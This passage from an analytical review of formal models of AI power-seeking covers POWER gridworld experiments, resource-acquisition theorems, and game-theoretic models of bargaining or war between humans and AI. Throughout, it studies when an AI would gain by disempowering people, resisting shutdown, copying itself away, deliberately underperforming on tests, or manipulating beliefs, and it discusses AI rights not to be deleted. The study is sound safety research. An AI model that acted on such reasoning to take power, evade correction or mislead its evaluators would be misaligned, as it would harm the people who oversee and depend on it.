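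Suppose instead that each agent cared only about its own cell and that neither could block the other. The AI's position would make no difference to the human's rewards or to her possible moves. Her frozen policy would still be optimal after the AI had learned, and her POWER would depend only on her own cell. Call it f(h), where h is her cell. In the same way, the AI's POWER would be g(a), where a is the AI's cell. Since every combination of h and a is a joint state,

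average of f(h) × g(a) = (average of f(h)) × (average of g(a))

The covariance is the difference between the two sides, so it is exactly 0. The correlation is therefore also 0, provided that some cells give more POWER than others. This would be true even if both agents had the same favourite cell, because each could occupy it without keeping the other out.

So in the experiments where agents could share cells, the negative correlation comes entirely from goals that depend on the other agent's position. In the experiments with blocking, the agents can also get in each other's way. Leaving out the states where they share a cell creates a slight negative correlation by itself. If each agent cared only about its own cell, were never blocked, and both agents had the same POWER in any given cell, that correlation would be −1/30, or about −0.03, which is much too small to explain −0.45. It is hard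 to say how much of the −0.45 comes from blocking and how much from the joint rewards without an experiment that keeps the blocking but gives each agent a goal about its own cell only.

A strip of three cells is enough to show how joint rewards produce the effect. In this example, both agents care only about the next step, and they can occupy the same cell. An agent at either end has two possible moves (stay, or go to the middle), and an agent in the middle has three.

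The human has to choose her move without knowing where the AI will go. For each cell she could move to, she averages her rewards over the places where the AI might be next, and she picks the cell with the best average. When the AI has three moves instead of two, she is averaging over more numbers. Averages of more random numbers lie closer to 1/2, so the best of them tends to be lower. The AI, by contrast, knows exactly what the frozen human will do, and simply takes the best of two or three rewards. This gives:

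| Human's cell | AI's cell | Human's POWER | AI's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | End | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| End | Middle | 0.595 | 0.750 |
| Middle | End | 0.675 | 0.667 |
| Middle | Middle | 0.642 | 0.750 |

If both ends are counted separately, there are nine joint states, and the correlation across them is about −0.42. Having more moves helps the AI but hurts the human, because she finds it harder to plan around an agent that could go to more places.

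The maze figures fit this explanation. A very short-sighted human with four possible moves would have a POWER of about 0.67 if the AI had three moves, as in a corridor, and about 0.65 if it had four, as at a junction. Harris and Suo's figures at γ = 0.1 were 0.680 and 0.653.

Defining rewards over joint positions is defensible, because people care about what others do, and an AI system could easily change the value of what people have without touching it, as a noisy factory changes the value of the house next door. A model in which nobody's actions mattered to anyone else would rule out most of what people worry about. But in these gridworlds, every step by one agent replaces all of the other's rewards with new random ones. Few real agents affect each other this much, and we can't use a model that assumes so much dependence to estimate how much to expect in the world.

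### Has the human lost anything?

A negative correlation compares one state with another. It means that the states where the AI has more POWER tend to be those where the human has less. To find out whether the AI's arrival has cost the human anything, we need to compare the same state in two worlds:

loss in state s = the human's POWER against the randomly moving AI − her POWER against the AI that has learned

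The correlation can be negative even when the human loses nothing. On the strip of three cells, the correlation is −0.42, but the loss is zero in every state. After learning, the AI goes to whichever cell its own rewards favour, and those rewards are unrelated to hers. From her point of view, it is still equally likely to go to any cell it can reach, just as when it moved at random, so her average reward at the next step is unchanged. The AI does gain, since moving at random would get it only 1/2 on average.

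Conversely, if the AI reduced the human's POWER by 0.2 in every state, she would suffer a serious loss but the correlation would not change, because subtracting the same amount from all her figures doesn't affect how they vary. Even a correlation of +1 could therefore, in principle, accompany a large loss.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. The short-sighted agents had the most negative correlation in the maze, at −0.54, but in the example above, moving the AI from the corridor to the junction reduced the human's POWER by only 0.027, or about 4%. In addition, the correlation counts every joint state equally, including states that the agents would hardly ever reach by following their policies.

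In their two-agent results, Harris and Suo report the human's POWER when the AI has learned, but don't compare it to the human's POWER when the AI moves randomly. A lone agent's POWER in the maze can't replace that comparison, because a lone agent's rewards depend only on its own cell. So the experiments don't establish whether the human lost POWER overall, or how much.

The human may well have lost some power when the agents were far-sighted. Over many steps, a trained AI returns to the states that reward it most and stays there, whereas the human prepared for an AI that wanders at random. A loss is most likely in the blocked corridor, because a randomly moving AI would soon leave the exit, but one that gained from blocking it could stay. The missing figures would be informative here, and in principle they are easy to get, since the first step of the procedure already includes the randomly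 moving AI.

### A human who cannot learn

The results are probably worse for the human because she can't adapt. She learned her way around the maze when the AI was no threat, so she had little reason to avoid the dead end. A person who had been trapped there once would learn to stay out, or at least to check where the AI was before going in.

How much this matters depends on whether people would have time to adjust. A reader of the second post suggested that AI systems might eventually learn far faster than people, but perhaps not at first. Harris agreed, and considers the model useful for the limiting case, where AI learns much faster, and less useful for the transition. If people lost power through a long series of small steps, they would have many chances to respond, which the model leaves out. But if an AI could gain a decisive advantage before people understood its strategy, treating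 the human as unable to adapt might be a reasonable simplification.

The model is also of little use for studying agents that are unsure of each other. Another reader asked whether a human and an AI that want exactly the same house built might still fight over materials, if neither could be sure the other would finish it and each gathered its own supply as protection. Harris replied that the model can't properly represent this situation, because the AI knows everything relevant about the human's policy, and the human learned hers without considering that there might be an intelligent AI at all. He said that, for similar reasons, the definition is of little use for a chess game between equals, where a good position is valuable partly because it lets a player respond to surprises.

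The results also depend on how the AI moves in the first step. Harris and Suo had it move randomly in all the two-agent results they published. In early tests, they found that if the AI instead followed a fixed pattern, the human usually became easier for it to exploit later. This makes sense, because a human who has practised only against a predictable partner has had no reason to guard against anything else. Harris and Suo recommended that someone study the alternatives systematically.

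### What Harris and Suo claimed

In the first post, Harris described the results as direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, at least in the settings studied. In the more cautious third post, Harris and Suo say their work is far from a comprehensive study, that they draw their conclusions from anecdotal examples, and that they had room for only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They present the results as existence proofs, meaning that the patterns can occur. They think instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust, but add that they could be wrong and that this would be good news.

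They also doubt that their rewards are realistic. Real rewards are often sparse, with most states worth little and a few worth a great deal, whereas in the gridworlds any value between 0 and 1 was equally likely. It isn't obvious how sparser rewards would change the results. If each agent wanted a different rare thing, they might seldom meet, but if those things were in the same place, the agents might compete more fiercely than any pair in the maze.

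Some public descriptions were bolder. Jeremie Harris, another co-founder of Gladstone AI, wrote an article called *New Research* to introduce a podcast interview with Edouard Harris. In it, he called the work the first experimental demonstration of power-seeking in AI. He also wrote that the research provides evidence that we should expect advanced AI and humans to compete over resources by default, and that preventing this may require extreme precision in designing AI systems. But the gridworlds contain no resources that one agent can use up, unless we count space in the runs where agents can't share a cell. And on the nine-cell grid, a goal correlation of only 0.2 was enough to remove the negative correlation. That figure has weaknesses, so it is poor evidence that alignment is easy, but it doesn't suggest that extreme precision is necessary either.

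### Later use of the code

Harris released the code for the experiments in October 2022 as an open-source package called POWERplay. It lets users reproduce the published figures, design their own gridworlds, and change the agents' starting policies. He expected that a capable graduate student could start reproducing the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week.

It is not clear that anyone outside Gladstone AI has published a replication. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites POWERplay as having made the incentives to seek power measurable and reproducible, including in worlds with several agents, and concludes that power-seeking is "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are now possible. But it only cites the 2022 work and does not run the code again. It also does not address the difference between valuing a position and seeking it. POWERplay estimates only how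 useful a state would be, and most optimal agents may still go somewhere else, as in the earlier detour example.

Other researchers have used gridworlds to study what happens if an AI system's objective refers directly to human power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the AI system tries to increase a measure of what people can achieve, so its goal is related to theirs. The researchers conclude that such a system would, by definition, not disempower humans. But they say it might also behave in less welcome ways, such as manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to let people pause or destroy it. A system that is useful to people has a reason to keep running for their sake. The researchers consider it crucial to test such systems in large environments with real people, who can change their minds about what to do next, unlike the human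 in the maze.

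## When would an AI agent gain by taking power from humans?

An AI agent can keep itself running without taking anything from anyone. Thorstad therefore accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. The argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue things such as power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. The shutdown theorem more naturally supports the claim that an agent already pursuing such a goal would resist being switched off. That resistance is a problem for people who plan to rely on an off switch, but it doesn't explain why the agent would have the goal in the first place.

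The theorem would explain why an agent would disempower humanity if that were the only way to avoid shutdown, but the robot arm in the workshop has easier ways. It could copy its software to another machine, or make itself so useful that the carpenter never wants to turn it off.

Thorstad considers two defenses of the conjecture by Turner and colleagues that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and has to stop people from using their own resources to close off those options. He answers that an agent may value options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that an agent that keeps its options open gains POWER, and so seeks power. But POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to reach its goals, and an agent could want POWER so that it can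 help humanity or save the whales.

A simple comparison shows what is missing. Let L be the value to the agent of leaving humans alone, S the value of successfully taking their power, F the value of trying and failing, and p the chance of success. Trying is better on average only if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > L

or, when success is better than failure,

p > (L − F) / (S − F)

Here L includes anything the agent could get through a deal, and S allows for whatever a struggle would destroy. If failing is worse than leaving people alone and S is no greater than L, the agent wouldn't gain by trying to take power, however likely it was to succeed. So it can gain only if humans have something it can use or are in its way. Even then, whether it gains depends on its chance of success and on how much it could win compared with what it could lose.

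### Taking resources from a region

The best-known model of the first condition, which predates the POWER theorems, comes from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016). It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent chooses an action in each region. Some actions require resources, such as energy, matter or a technology, and some produce new resources, which the agent can then spend in any region. The agent values only the final state of each region, and it chooses the plan with the highest total value.

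The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region is worth the same to it. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that produces new resources and has no lasting cost. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later pay it back. (Their formal definition is stricter, because the plan has to return whatever it uses at every step.) They prove three theorems:

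- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and one of its best plans leaves enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there, then at least one of its best plans draws new resources from that region.
- If those resources would also pay for a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then all of its best plans draw resources from the region.
- The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, if the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

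The proofs are simple, because extra resources never reduce what the agent can do. It can always leave them unused.

Suppose the arm values each chair in its workshop at 1, and the difference between the best and worst states of the carpenter's house at 3. It has timber for six chairs. If it could get enough timber from her house for four more, all of its best plans involve taking some, because the extra chairs would be worth 4 and the harm to the house could count for at most 3. If it could get enough for only two more, the theorem doesn't show whether it would take any. It still might if, by its own standards, this did the house little harm.

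Thorstad's paper describes two kinds of severe misalignment that correspond to the two sides of this comparison. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans. In rapid swamping, an agent may give that harm considerable weight, but it values something else so much that it could achieve enough of that thing to outweigh the harm. Ordinary misalignment need not involve either. For example, an AI system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous.

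### The Bit Universe

An agent can draw resources from a region without hurting anyone who lives there. Putting a solar panel on an unused roof, for example, would satisfy the theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a stronger result in a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region.

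Suppose humans live in a region with the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, and the agent cares only about another region with the bits 0, 0, 0, 0. If it leaves the humans alone, it can score at most 2, by burning two of its own bits and turning the other two into 1s. If it burns all four human bits, leaving the humans with only Xs, it can turn all four of its own bits into 1s and score 4.

Now suppose each 1 in the human region counts for 2 and each 1 in the other region still counts for 1. The agent then moves resources into the human region instead of out of it. It burns three bits in its own region and uses the energy to turn both human 0s and its own last bit into 1s, for a score of 9. The human region becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, which is a loss for the humans if they wanted to keep 1, 0, 1, 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent either uses up a region or rearranges it to suit its own values.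 They argue that human preferences are too complicated for those values to match by chance.

Thorstad thinks the first case shows little, because it was already obvious that an agent with no concern for humans would treat them badly. He compares it to his own lack of concern for the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds up every morning. On the second case, he replies that designers could give the human region a high weight. But a high weight didn't help in the example, because it determines how much the agent cares about the region, not which states it prefers there. Thorstad's objection is better read as a point about evidence. The Bit Universe starts with an agent that wants the wrong thing, so it can't show how likely designers are to build one.

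He also suggests some simple safeguards. An agent could multiply the value of each act by the probability q that humans would judge it not to be catastrophic, or by q². An act worth 100 with a q of 0.1 would then count for 10 or for 1. A harmless act worth 20 with a q of 0.95 would count for 19 or about 18, so the agent would choose the harmless one. But if the catastrophic act were worth 10,000, the agent would choose it under either rule. Thorstad's other suggestion, that the agent ignore every act whose q falls below some threshold, doesn't have this weakness, but it still relies on the agent to estimate q well.

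Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent that can take resources from the asteroid belt may still want Earth's as well. They are responding to writers who think a powerful AI would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant in space. In their view, the agent would gain by taking Earth's resources if it got more from them than the extra resources it used up in taking them. They estimate that each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on it hold around 100 million joules of chemical energy. People have long got more from such resources than they used up in getting them, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it hard to believe that a much more capable agent couldn't.

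This reply is sound for the agent in their model, but the model makes taking things unusually easy. The agent acts in every region at the same time, so work on Earth doesn't delay its work elsewhere. It has no reason to hurry, because only the final state counts. The people in the human region are only part of how that region responds to the agent's actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model can handle other agents only if the agent has some general method for predicting what will happen in the regions where those other agents live.

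### A universe in two halves

Turner describes an extreme case in which humans have nothing that an AI can use. People write the AI's utility function, and from then on they live in the left half of a universe while the AI lives in the right half. Nothing can pass between the two. The AI's utility is the sum of one part that depends on the left half and another that depends on the right. Whatever it does, the left half adds the same constant to its expected utility, and this constant cancels out when the AI compares its options. The AI therefore has no reason to seek power over people, however badly its goals fit theirs. (Turner sets aside agents with unusual decision theories, which might commit in advance to harming people who didn't arrange the left half to their liking.)

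The example shows that the danger a power-seeking AI poses to people depends on its environment as well as its goals. In the real world, people and AI systems interact, because they share a planet and AI systems run on hardware that people own, power and maintain. The example doesn't show that alignment is easy, since the AI could still turn its own half into something its makers would hate.

In that world, people may matter to an AI both for what they have and for what they might do. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to calculate digits of π. As Gallow reports, Bostrom thinks it would often have reason to collect unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats, and that humans might be both a resource and a threat. The Bit Universe covers only the resources. An AI concerned only with preventing interference might be content with much less than people's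 land and energy, such as a secure power supply and an off switch that nobody else could reach.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

An AI can live among people and still have no use for what they own, like Gallow's agent that is in a hurry to deliver milk. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model gives a similar result even for an agent that isn't in a hurry. Suppose the arm wants six chairs, has enough timber for them, and doesn't value a seventh. The carpenter's timber can't improve on that, so the second theorem doesn't apply. If the arm is indifferent to her house, the first theorem may still apply, in which case some of the arm's best plans take her timber. But the arm would choose one of its other best plans if taking the timber had even a slight disadvantage.

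Chairs can go wrong, however, and an agent that has enough timber may still want to be more certain of success. Suppose the arm has a 99% chance of ending up with its six chairs. Taking over the carpenter's house would raise this to 99.9%, and a failed attempt would reduce it to 50%. The required chance of success is then

(0.99 − 0.5) / (0.999 − 0.5) = 0.98

so the arm should try only if it is more than 98% sure of succeeding. If a failed attempt would merely reduce its chance of getting the chairs to 98%, a 53% chance of success would be enough. A goal that is easy to satisfy therefore protects people fairly well as long as a failed attempt would cost the AI something. It protects them much less if the AI can try again and again at almost no risk.

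Designers might instead build an agent that doesn't maximise anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which an agent carries out any plan that is good enough. They doubt that this would reliably be safe, because building a second, powerful agent that pursues the same goal without limit would easily be good enough.

An agent may also hold back because it has some concern for people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily obliterate all their competitors. They suggest that a state may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other states. The third theorem covers this situation, and in it a modest concern is enough for restraint if the gain from taking power is also modest. But most states could not conquer all their competitors if they tried, so we can't tell from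 their behaviour how much of their restraint comes from concern.

### What an AI would lose

Taking power from people can also reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with, a point Thorstad takes from Gallow. If only the carpenter can repair the arm, locking her out gives it some planks but rules out every plan that involves a repair. She may also bring in customers or invent a joint that the arm would never have thought of. These losses reduce S in the comparison above, perhaps to below L.

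How far this protects people depends on whether the AI needs them to be free or only alive. An AI that wanted repairs might be able to force the carpenter to make them, which would leave her alive but without power. It could not so easily force her to have good ideas or to trust it. The protection would also weaken as machines learned to do more of what people do, although an AI whose goals involved people directly, such as one that enjoyed arguing with humans, would always need some of them.

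Gallow adds that having more options isn't always an advantage. Choosing among many options takes effort, and an agent with far more options than everyone else may attract resentment and competition. The effort would probably matter little to a very capable AI. Resentment could matter a great deal, but only while the people who felt it could act on it.

### How good a chance does the agent need?

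Gallow observes that being a billionaire would probably help him achieve his goals, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might well fail. An AI must also weigh the chance of failure, and the formal measure of POWER can be used to show how.

Suppose rewards are again independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, so that the best of n outcomes averages n/(n + 1). If the AI leaves humans alone, it can choose among three outcomes, worth 3/4 on average. If it succeeds in taking their power, it can choose among five, worth 5/6. If it fails, it is stuck with a single outcome, worth 1/2. The average value of trying is higher only if

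p × 5/6 + (1 − p) × 1/2 > 3/4

which means that p must be greater than 0.75. The two extra options add only 1/12 to the average, while failure takes away 1/4, so the agent needs odds of better than three to one.

The better the AI's peaceful alternative, the higher the chance it needs:

| Options if it leaves humans alone | Average value | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Any chance at all |
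| 2 | 2/3 | More than 50% |
| 3 | 3/4 | More than 75% |
| 4 | 4/5 | More than 90% |

An AI with only one peaceful option has nothing to lose by trying to take power, because failing is no worse on average than doing nothing. An AI that expects people to shut it down whatever it does might be in this position. People could give it a reason not to try by offering it a better alternative or by making failure worse than shutdown.

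These thresholds compare averages over goals, not the number of goals for which trying is the better choice. Trying can have the higher average value even if it is the worse choice for most goals. Suppose the five options after a success include the three that the AI had anyway. For three goals in five, one of those three is still the best, so the AI gains nothing by succeeding. At a 90% chance of success, trying has the higher average value, 0.80 against 0.75, but it is the better choice for only about 45% of goals. Whenever there is any chance of failure, trying is the better choice for fewer than half of the goals. The average is higher because the goals that benefit from the new options benefit by more than the others lose.

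The two measures agree when the AI has only one peaceful option. If that option is also among the five it would have after a success, then trying to take power is better for a share of goals equal to 1/2 + p/3, where p is the chance of success. Even a 10% chance makes trying better for about 53% of goals. A forecast based on such a model therefore depends heavily on what the AI could do without taking power, and on whether the forecaster counts goals or averages over them.

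Gallow describes a similar tension in a forum comment about Sia, his agent with random desires. Her bias towards having more choices later favours power-seeking plans, while her bias towards leaving less to chance counts against them. He writes that he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would seek power more readily than humans do because it could get power at a much lower cost. He objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires. His objection is fair for costs, but it doesn't apply to the chance of success. A more capable agent is more likely to succeed at most things, whatever it wants, so greater capability can make taking power worthwhile for an agent even if its goals stay the same.

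### How large is the prize?

In the example with three peaceful options, the AI would need about a 51% chance of success to gain by trying to take power, even if success gave it a hundred options instead of five. No number of options would bring this below 50%, because the best of three rewards is already worth 3/4 on average and no reward can be more than 1. The calculation would be different for an agent that finds almost every outcome disappointing.

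Tarsney considers the extreme case of absolute power, in which an agent can always get its favourite outcome. No situation is better for the agent, whatever it wants. Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, and it may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. But a small change in the probabilities an agent can bring about makes only a small change in how well it can do, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, except those that already do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it.

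To make his exceptions exact, suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and failure is worth 0. The chance of success it needs is then (L − 0)/(1 − 0) = L, where L is the value of leaving people alone. An agent that expects 0.95 without taking power should try only if it is more than 95% likely to succeed, while one that expects only 0.02 should try even if its chance is one in thirty. So even when absolute power is worth as much as it could be, an agent's willingness to try for it depends on its goals and on how well it does if people keep their power.

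The comparison also helps explain why Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict less in a world of many powerful parties. S and p are both lower there, and L may be reasonably high because an agent that doesn't seek power keeps options such as a quiet and carefree private life. So the same AI, with the same goals, could be harmless in one world and dangerous in another.

All of this assumes that an AI could gain power only by taking it from people, which nobody has proved. In June 2025, Tarsney left open the question of when disempowering other agents is a convergent instrumental goal, and it is not clear that anyone has answered it since. Thorstad's later paper criticises the existing theorems but doesn't offer a new one. Basteck and Lojkine's 2025 measure of power over others concerns how much one agent can affect another's outcome, not whether the first agent would gain by reducing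 the other's power.

By Tarsney's inclusion-based definition, an AI would gain power by disempowering people if it could then bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, and some that it couldn't. An AI with unknown goals would then be more likely than not to disempower them, provided that it could do so without sacrificing anything or risking failure. But the AI would lose the ability to achieve anything that required the willing help of free people. A proof based on this definition would therefore have to assume that the AI no longer needs such help for anything it might want.

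## Would AI agents and humans fight or strike a bargain?

Whether an AI would gain by trying to take power depends partly on what it could get by leaving humans alone, including through a deal. Humans can offer it better terms, and they have a reason to, because they would also lose something in a fight. A commenter on Dung's argument for near-term disempowerment noted that many social scientists think war usually brings heavy losses, and that if so, it makes sense to expect AI agents to compromise with humans.

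Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight, when under very broad conditions there is a settlement both would prefer to war. His two main answers were that each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, and that one side may be unable to make a promise the other can believe.

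### The bargaining range

Suppose an AI and humanity both want a prize worth 1, and the winner of a fight takes all of it. The AI would win with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The AI then expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, and humans expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Humans get more than 0.2 from any split that gives the AI less than 0.8, so both sides do better than fighting if they agree to a split that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8.

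This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is the total value that a fight would destroy. The two sides' interests are completely opposed when they divide the prize, but the game isn't constant-sum, because fighting reduces the total they could share.

The bargaining range depends on who would win a fight, not on who owns the prize now. If humans start with 0.9 of the prize, the AI would rather fight than accept the remaining 0.1, so humans have to give up at least another 0.5 to avoid a fight.

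The example assumes that the value of a share is proportional to its size. An AI that needed nearly the whole prize to achieve its goal might value a share of 0.8 at almost nothing, and would then prefer to fight. Some prizes can't be divided at all, such as control of the AI's off switch. In principle, the two sides could avoid the losses from fighting by tossing a weighted coin that gives the AI a 70% chance of getting everything. But if the AI lost the toss, it would do better to fight than to accept the result. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really about whether the parties can keep their promises.

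### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and humans put it at 0.5. The AI demands at least 0.8, but humans will give up at most 0.6. With these costs, no deal is possible whenever the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 0.2.

The two sides could compare evidence of their strength, but each has a reason to bluff. Suppose humans don't know whether they face a strong AI, which would win a fight with probability 0.7, or a weak one, which would win with probability 0.3. The strong AI accepts no share below 0.6, while the weak one accepts 0.2. If humans offer 0.6, either AI accepts and they keep 0.4. If they offer 0.2, a weak AI accepts and they keep 0.8, but a strong AI fights and they can expect only 0.2. The low offer is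 better on average if they think the AI is more than one-third likely to be weak. A weak AI would claim to be strong to get the better offer, so humans can't take a strong AI's word for its strength, even though it is telling the truth.

Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such failures are unusually likely between humans and AI. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war. Nobody has fought an AI, biological weapons may be useless against it, and its designers may be unable to tell from its inner workings what it would do in a new situation. Goldstein recognises that this uncertainty doesn't imply disagreement, because both sides might be equally uncertain. But he expects AI agents and humans to analyse evidence differently. He also thinks many people will assume that an AI could never be more than a docile tool, and people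 who are certain that humans would win have little reason to offer concessions.

He proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, war games, and more research into how AI systems work internally. These would help with honest mistakes, but they would help less if an AI could deliberately do badly on the tests, because humans would also need a way to detect that.

### Promises and shifts in strength

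Even if both sides know the odds exactly, they may fight because the odds are going to change. Let the prize be worth 1 in each of two periods, and suppose that a war in the first period settles both. The AI would win a war now with probability 0.3, but its chance rises to 0.95 in the second period. War costs each side 0.1. If humans fight now, they expect

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3

If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize in the first period. In the second, the AI can expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from fighting, so it will leave them at most 0.15. Peace is therefore worth no more than

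1 + 0.15 = 1.15

and humans do better by fighting first.

Yet both sides would prefer a deal to war. The AI expects only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the war. If it gave humans all of the first prize and 0.4 of the second, humans would get 1.4 and the AI 0.6. The AI would promise this today, but once it was stronger it could demand 0.85 of the second prize. This is a commitment problem. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains for states, both sides know that such a guarantee will be worthless once the rising side is dominant.

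In this example, humans fight first only if the AI's later chance of winning is above 0.8. If it rose to just 0.75, humans could get up to 1.35 from peace, and the AI would get at least 0.65 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. The AI would thus gain by accepting a limit on its own growth, provided that humans could check and enforce the limit.

Goldstein also favours capping AI capabilities, but he sees no obvious compromise over an AI's right to improve itself, because even a limited right shifts power. He thinks an off switch raises the same problem, since an AI that accepts one becomes weaker and so has less bargaining power later. He compares this to a dispute over high ground that would give whichever army held it a decisive advantage. The two-period example suggests that a small shift in power need not lead to war, but Goldstein gives reasons to expect large shifts. More data and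 computing power predictably improve AI systems, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly be able to improve their successors.

A large advantage from striking first can have the same effect without any growth. Suppose the prize is worth 1, whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Each side then expects 0.6 from attacking first, and no division of the prize can give both sides that much. According to Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), Powell showed that this is equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power, because a side that waits lets the advantage pass to its opponent.

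Commitment problems may not keep a war going until one side is destroyed. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon says they explain some cases well, such as the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender in the Second World War. But he points out that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain if neither side can trust the other.

### Why the law might make conflict the default

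Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law would leave humans and AI agents unable to trust each other. They consider AI agents that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans, though they could be considerably weaker or stronger. The law treats such an agent as its owner's property. A company would rather have an AI that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, and the law lets it delete or retrain the less suitable one. This gives the AI a reason to resist, and police and governments would help the company overcome that resistance. The company benefits from shutting the AI down, but other people bear most of the risk of retaliation.

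Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, had already complained that researchers neglect the possibility of an AI coming to see humans as a threat to its existence. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a game, which they believe is the first formal model of its kind. To attack is to try to disempower the other side permanently, and to ignore is to leave it alone. The AI's payoff comes first:

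| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help either, since it already expects humans to shut it down.

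The prediction depends on the payoff of 5,000 for an unopposed attack. If that payoff were only 2,900, leaving each other alone would also be an equilibrium, without any change in the law. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to resolve. They also think it plausibly describes the default situation, but their argument for this depends on a judgement about how much an attacker could gain and how much a war would destroy.

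They also consider giving AI agents basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans would still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it better. If this gave the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500, the AI would rather obey than get 1,000 in a fight, and humans would rather have its labour than leave it alone and get 3,000. However, a small change in the payoffs can make this arrangement impossible. If an unopposed attack yields 3,999, humans have only 3,999 to divide, which isn't enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000. Because humans would give something up by honouring these protections, an AI would also have reason to doubt that they would do so.

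### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI agents make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as corporations can. Courts can enforce ordinary sales, although they can't enforce a promise not to conquer the world. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time to use as it likes. Both sides gain because each values what it receives more than what it gives up. The proposal includes property rights because a contract is worth little to an AI whose owner can take the proceeds.

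In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3, far less than the 5,000 from an unopposed attack. But trade can continue, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has accumulated 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the long-run gains from trade can make peace the better choice for both.

They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally only mean that more rounds are needed. But with a discount factor of γ per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At γ = 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough. The threshold is harder to meet when rounds are longer. If the parties trade daily, they can discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade, but if they trade once a year, they can discount it by only 0.06%.

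A risk that trade will end has the same effect as discounting future rewards. If trade has a 0.1% chance of ending after each round, the expected gains from it are 3,000, even for an AI that cares equally about all future rewards. A known end date is worse, because attacking in the last round is worth up to 5,000 and trading is worth 3, so both sides would attack. Each would foresee this and try to strike one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that nobody knows in advance when trade will end.

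Even when trade is worth more than an attack, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and the other payoffs stay as they were. Each side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade. If trade is worth 20,000, a likelihood of just over 6% is enough. Salib and Goldstein think law can help by giving everyone the same expectations. Without a change in the law, they say, judges are unlikely to enforce an AI's contracts, and companies are unlikely to give their obsolete AI systems bank accounts.

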